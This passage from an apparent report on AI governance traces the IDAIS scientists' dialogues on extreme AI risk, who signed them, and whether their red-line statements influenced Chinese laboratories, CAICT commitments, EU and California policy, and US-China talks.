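The signatories mostly seem to have little power over the systems they worry about, judging by the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. None of the 19 people who signed at Ditchley worked for a company that builds leading general-purpose models, and only two signatories did at each of the next three meetings. In Beijing, the two were the chief executive of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice and Shanghai, was the only employee of a leading American AI company. None of the signatories came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

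The organisers have tried to make up for this by taking the statements to people in power. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Ya-Qin Zhang claimed that governments, including China's, had used the statements as references for policy (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). As one of the conveners, he was in a position to know, but he also had an interest in making the meetings look influential.

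### Traces in later texts

Shanghai AI Lab, which helped host the 2025 dialogue, has done the most to develop the idea. The Venice signatories, who included two of its researchers, wrote that models below the early-warning thresholds need only "limited testing and evaluation", while those above need "more rigorous assurance mechanisms". Three months later, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang et al., 2024) used almost the same sentence to describe the laboratory's "yellow line". The laboratory and the Venice group may have influenced each other, since the laboratory's director had proposed yellow and red lines in July 2024, before the Venice meeting.

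The laboratory then tested 18 models against its lines and specified that a model's development or release should be suspended if the model crossed a red line. The laboratory builds its own models, so it could follow this rule. None of the models crossed a red line in 2025, so the rule did not require any suspensions.

Another Chinese text shows that signing a statement can change little. Wei Kai, who signed in Shanghai, heads the AI institute at CAICT, a Chinese research academy that advises the government. Within days of the dialogue, a new version of CAICT's voluntary safety commitments for companies came out, with 22 signatories. The companies promised to prevent risks "in frontier fields", but the document did not define those risks, according to Concordia AI, whose head also signed the Shanghai statement.

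Elsewhere, the dialogues are linked to policy mostly through people who worked on both. Bengio helped write the EU's code, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who signed in Venice, went on to co-lead California's expert report. They may have brought ideas from the dialogues into that work, or the reverse. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements, which shows only that officials had read them.

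In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, warned of "loss of control" in a speech on AI. The China specialist Rebecca Arcesati wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known mention of the risk in connection with AI specifically. She doubted that he meant what safety researchers mean by the phrase, because Chinese officials also use "control" for political control and cybersecurity. Neither she nor another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu, credited the dialogues. Lu thought China's leaders were taking safety more seriously because Chinese models were approaching the frontier.

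That month, Lu described US-China talks on AI as "still taking shape". In September, after President Trump met Xi, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI. This resembles the London signatories' request in April that the two countries recognise a common threat and share information about it. But no public evidence seems to connect the talks with the scientists' statements, and the break-in at Hugging Face had given both governments a more immediate reason to talk.
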